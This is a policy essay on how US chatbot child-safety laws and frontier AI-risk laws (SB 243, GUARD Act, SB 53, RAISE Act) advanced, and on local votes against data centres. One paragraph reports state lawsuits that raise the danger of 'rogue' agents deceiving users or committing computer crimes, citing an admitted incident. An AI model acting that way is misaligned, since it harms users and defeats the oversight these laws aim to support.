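State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, working with groups that campaign on AI safety. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, then asked a group of academic experts for advice. SB 53 drew on their report, and the AI company Anthropic endorsed the bill.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act requires safety plans, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office to oversee them.

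| Law | Main backers | Time from introduction to signature | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (chatbots) | Padilla, with Megan Garcia | Under nine months | In force since January 2026 |
| GUARD Act (chatbots) | Hawley and Blumenthal, with bereaved parents | Unsigned after 13 months | Approved in committee |
| SB 53 (catastrophic risk) | Wiener, with AI safety groups | Under nine months | In force since January 2026 |
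| RAISE Act (catastrophic risk) | Bores and Gounardes, with AI safety groups | About nine months | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Of the three laws that passed, the one with a known victim did not pass noticeably faster than the others. However, California's law on catastrophic risk took about 20 months if counted from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024. New York had also put safeguards on companion chatbots into its budget in May 2025, so each state's governor signed both a chatbot law and a frontier law within the same year.

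Known victims seem to have made more difference in Congress, where the chatbot bills won unanimous committee votes and the frontier bills struggled. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several bipartisan proposals. One, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and another would require a "kill switch" in powerful models. None seemed to have enough support to pass. By the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiators might not even introduce a joint bill before the midterm elections.

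Victims may also help a law survive. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, probably including much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 also called for a federal law to override state rules on AI, but it exempted those on child safety. Politicians who want to override state AI laws evidently see a downside to overriding the ones that protect children.

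### Whether the concern has spread

Some bereaved parents have backed limits that go well beyond chatbots. In December 2025, The Verge reported that more than 150 parents had written to Hochul urging her to sign the RAISE Act without changes. Some of them said they had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media. One of the two groups that sent the letter, the Tech Oversight Project, also campaigned for the GUARD Act and welcomed the committee's vote on it (The Tech Oversight Project, 2026). This is the clearest link between chatbot laws and broader AI laws. But the legislature had passed the RAISE Act six months earlier, so the letter cannot have caused its passage, and Hochul signed a weaker version than the parents wanted.

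Another link is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risks, helped to organise. Its supporters include Parents RISE!, a campaign group of parents whose families have suffered harm online, as well as trade unions and religious organisations. One of its principles is headed "No Superintelligence Race". But signing a long list of principles is weak evidence of concern about any one of them, and a parents' group might have joined because the declaration also covers company accountability.

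Legislators have connected the issues too. Hawley and Blumenthal, the GUARD Act's sponsors, have another bill that would make the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. But the two senators published a plan to license advanced AI in September 2023, five months before Sewell Setzer died, so their interest in frontier models did not grow out of the chatbot cases. More likely, politicians who already distrusted AI companies took up both issues.

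The October lawsuits are a better example of one concern leading to another. Most of the states' allegations are about physical harm, children's data and users who become dependent on ChatGPT. But Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also raise the danger of "rogue" agents, AI systems that act on their own and might commit computer crimes or deceive their users, and that they cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa makes a separate legal claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Attorneys general suing over harm to children evidently found it natural to add a danger associated with frontier models, but they could do so only because OpenAI had admitted to a real incident.

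Child safety and catastrophic risk can also compete for committee time. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By September he was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The draft would let the government block the release of unsafe models. The delay was short and one cancelled session is weak evidence, but committee time is limited, and lawmakers may well give it first to a cause represented by grieving families.

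A series of warnings from people inside the industry brought catastrophic risk back to Congress that September. The warnings also reached parents. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation concerned with AI and jobs, reading posts about human extinction just after leaving her four-year-old at school. She said that she had "immediately reacted to it as a mother." There is no sign that a chatbot case had prepared her to take the warnings seriously.

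So far the concern has spread most readily to other products that children use. In November 2026, Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced a bill connected with the gaming platform Roblox. It would let families harmed by technology products sue even if they had accepted terms requiring private arbitration, according to CBS News' *Hawley, Durbin introduce Roblox safety bill ahead of first-ever congressional hearing*. This right could also help families sue an AI developer, but only after someone has been harmed.

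The legal route that Trippenbach and colleagues describe works only if new rules create powers that also help against catastrophic risks, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. SB 243 requires neither, and its reports go to a suicide prevention office, which has no reason to know whether a model can help design a weapon. Its right to sue is the part most likely to set a precedent. The GUARD Act relies on a ban, labels and penalties, and the ban is close to the age limit that Trippenbach and colleagues feared might be as far as legislators would go. SB 53 and the RAISE Act created more of the relevant powers, and their backers obtained them directly.

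### Social media, agreement and cost

Parents were already angry about social media when the first chatbot cases appeared, which may explain much of what followed. In June 2025, before the public had heard of Adam Raine, a survey by Trippenbach and colleagues found that 69 per cent of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Many respondents also named social media companies and their leaders as a problem. Ambrose, who works for a technology policy think tank and warns against "moral panic", complains that many chatbot bills copy age checks, content restrictions and bans from social media bills. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' suits against OpenAI also make claims similar to those they made against Meta, which settled with them in August 2026.

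The history of the Kids Online Safety Act suggests that bereaved parents can help a bill advance a long way without it becoming law. Blumenthal and a Republican colleague introduced it in 2022, and parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths campaigned for it. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports another unanimous committee vote in August 2026, more than four years after the bill was introduced. The GUARD Act could easily stall in the same way.

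The known victims probably determined when legislators took up chatbots. Anger at social media does not fully explain the timing, because it was just as strong in early 2024, when hardly any legislators were writing chatbot bills. Garcia's lawsuit gave Padilla a case to cite, and the social media campaigns supplied allies and ready-made remedies.

Agreement between the parties is a less convincing explanation, because the frontier bills also had sponsors from both parties. Protecting children does appeal to both, and messages about children also did well in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking. But the Philadelphia Inquirer quotes a Future of Life Institute spokesman boasting that AI has united Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar later announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable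 than humans. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out that the dispute does not split along the usual left-right lines. The people with most power over the agenda opposed the frontier bills. Trump called the issue a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China.

Nobody argues that banning AI companions for fourteen-year-olds would make America fall behind China. The difference in cost also fits what happened in California, where Newsom vetoed the stricter bill and signed the milder one on both subjects. Whether or not there were known victims, the legislation that passed mostly required companies to publish plans, give warnings and report problems. Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, so a ban would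 have cost it little by the time the Senate committee voted.

Even when rules would cost companies little, they still try to reduce that cost. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology firms are trying to get state rules drafted to exempt some of their main products. The story features Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide within a year of starting to use chatbots. A parent like her can persuade legislators that they must pass a law, but lobbyists have more influence over its definitions.

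### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on data centres, one part of the AI industry. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in ten states, most of which would restrict construction. Voters opposed data centres in nearly every measure, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

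No known victim led these campaigns. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which residents expected to affect them. A vote in a small town also has a real chance of deciding the result, unlike a letter to a senator about extinction.

A measure usually reaches the ballot where opponents are already organised, so these towns were probably more hostile than most, and their results do not show that voters elsewhere feel the same way. A vote against a building also does not show what the voter thinks of AI. Some voters may have had no other chance to object to AI, while others would have rejected any large, noisy building that used as much power. Exit polls could have separated the two motives by asking about a warehouse or factory of the same size.

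AI can evidently become a voting issue without a sympathetic victim. But these votes are a limited way to prevent a catastrophe, because a company that one town turns away can build its data center in another, and the measures set no safety rules for the models that run in data centers.
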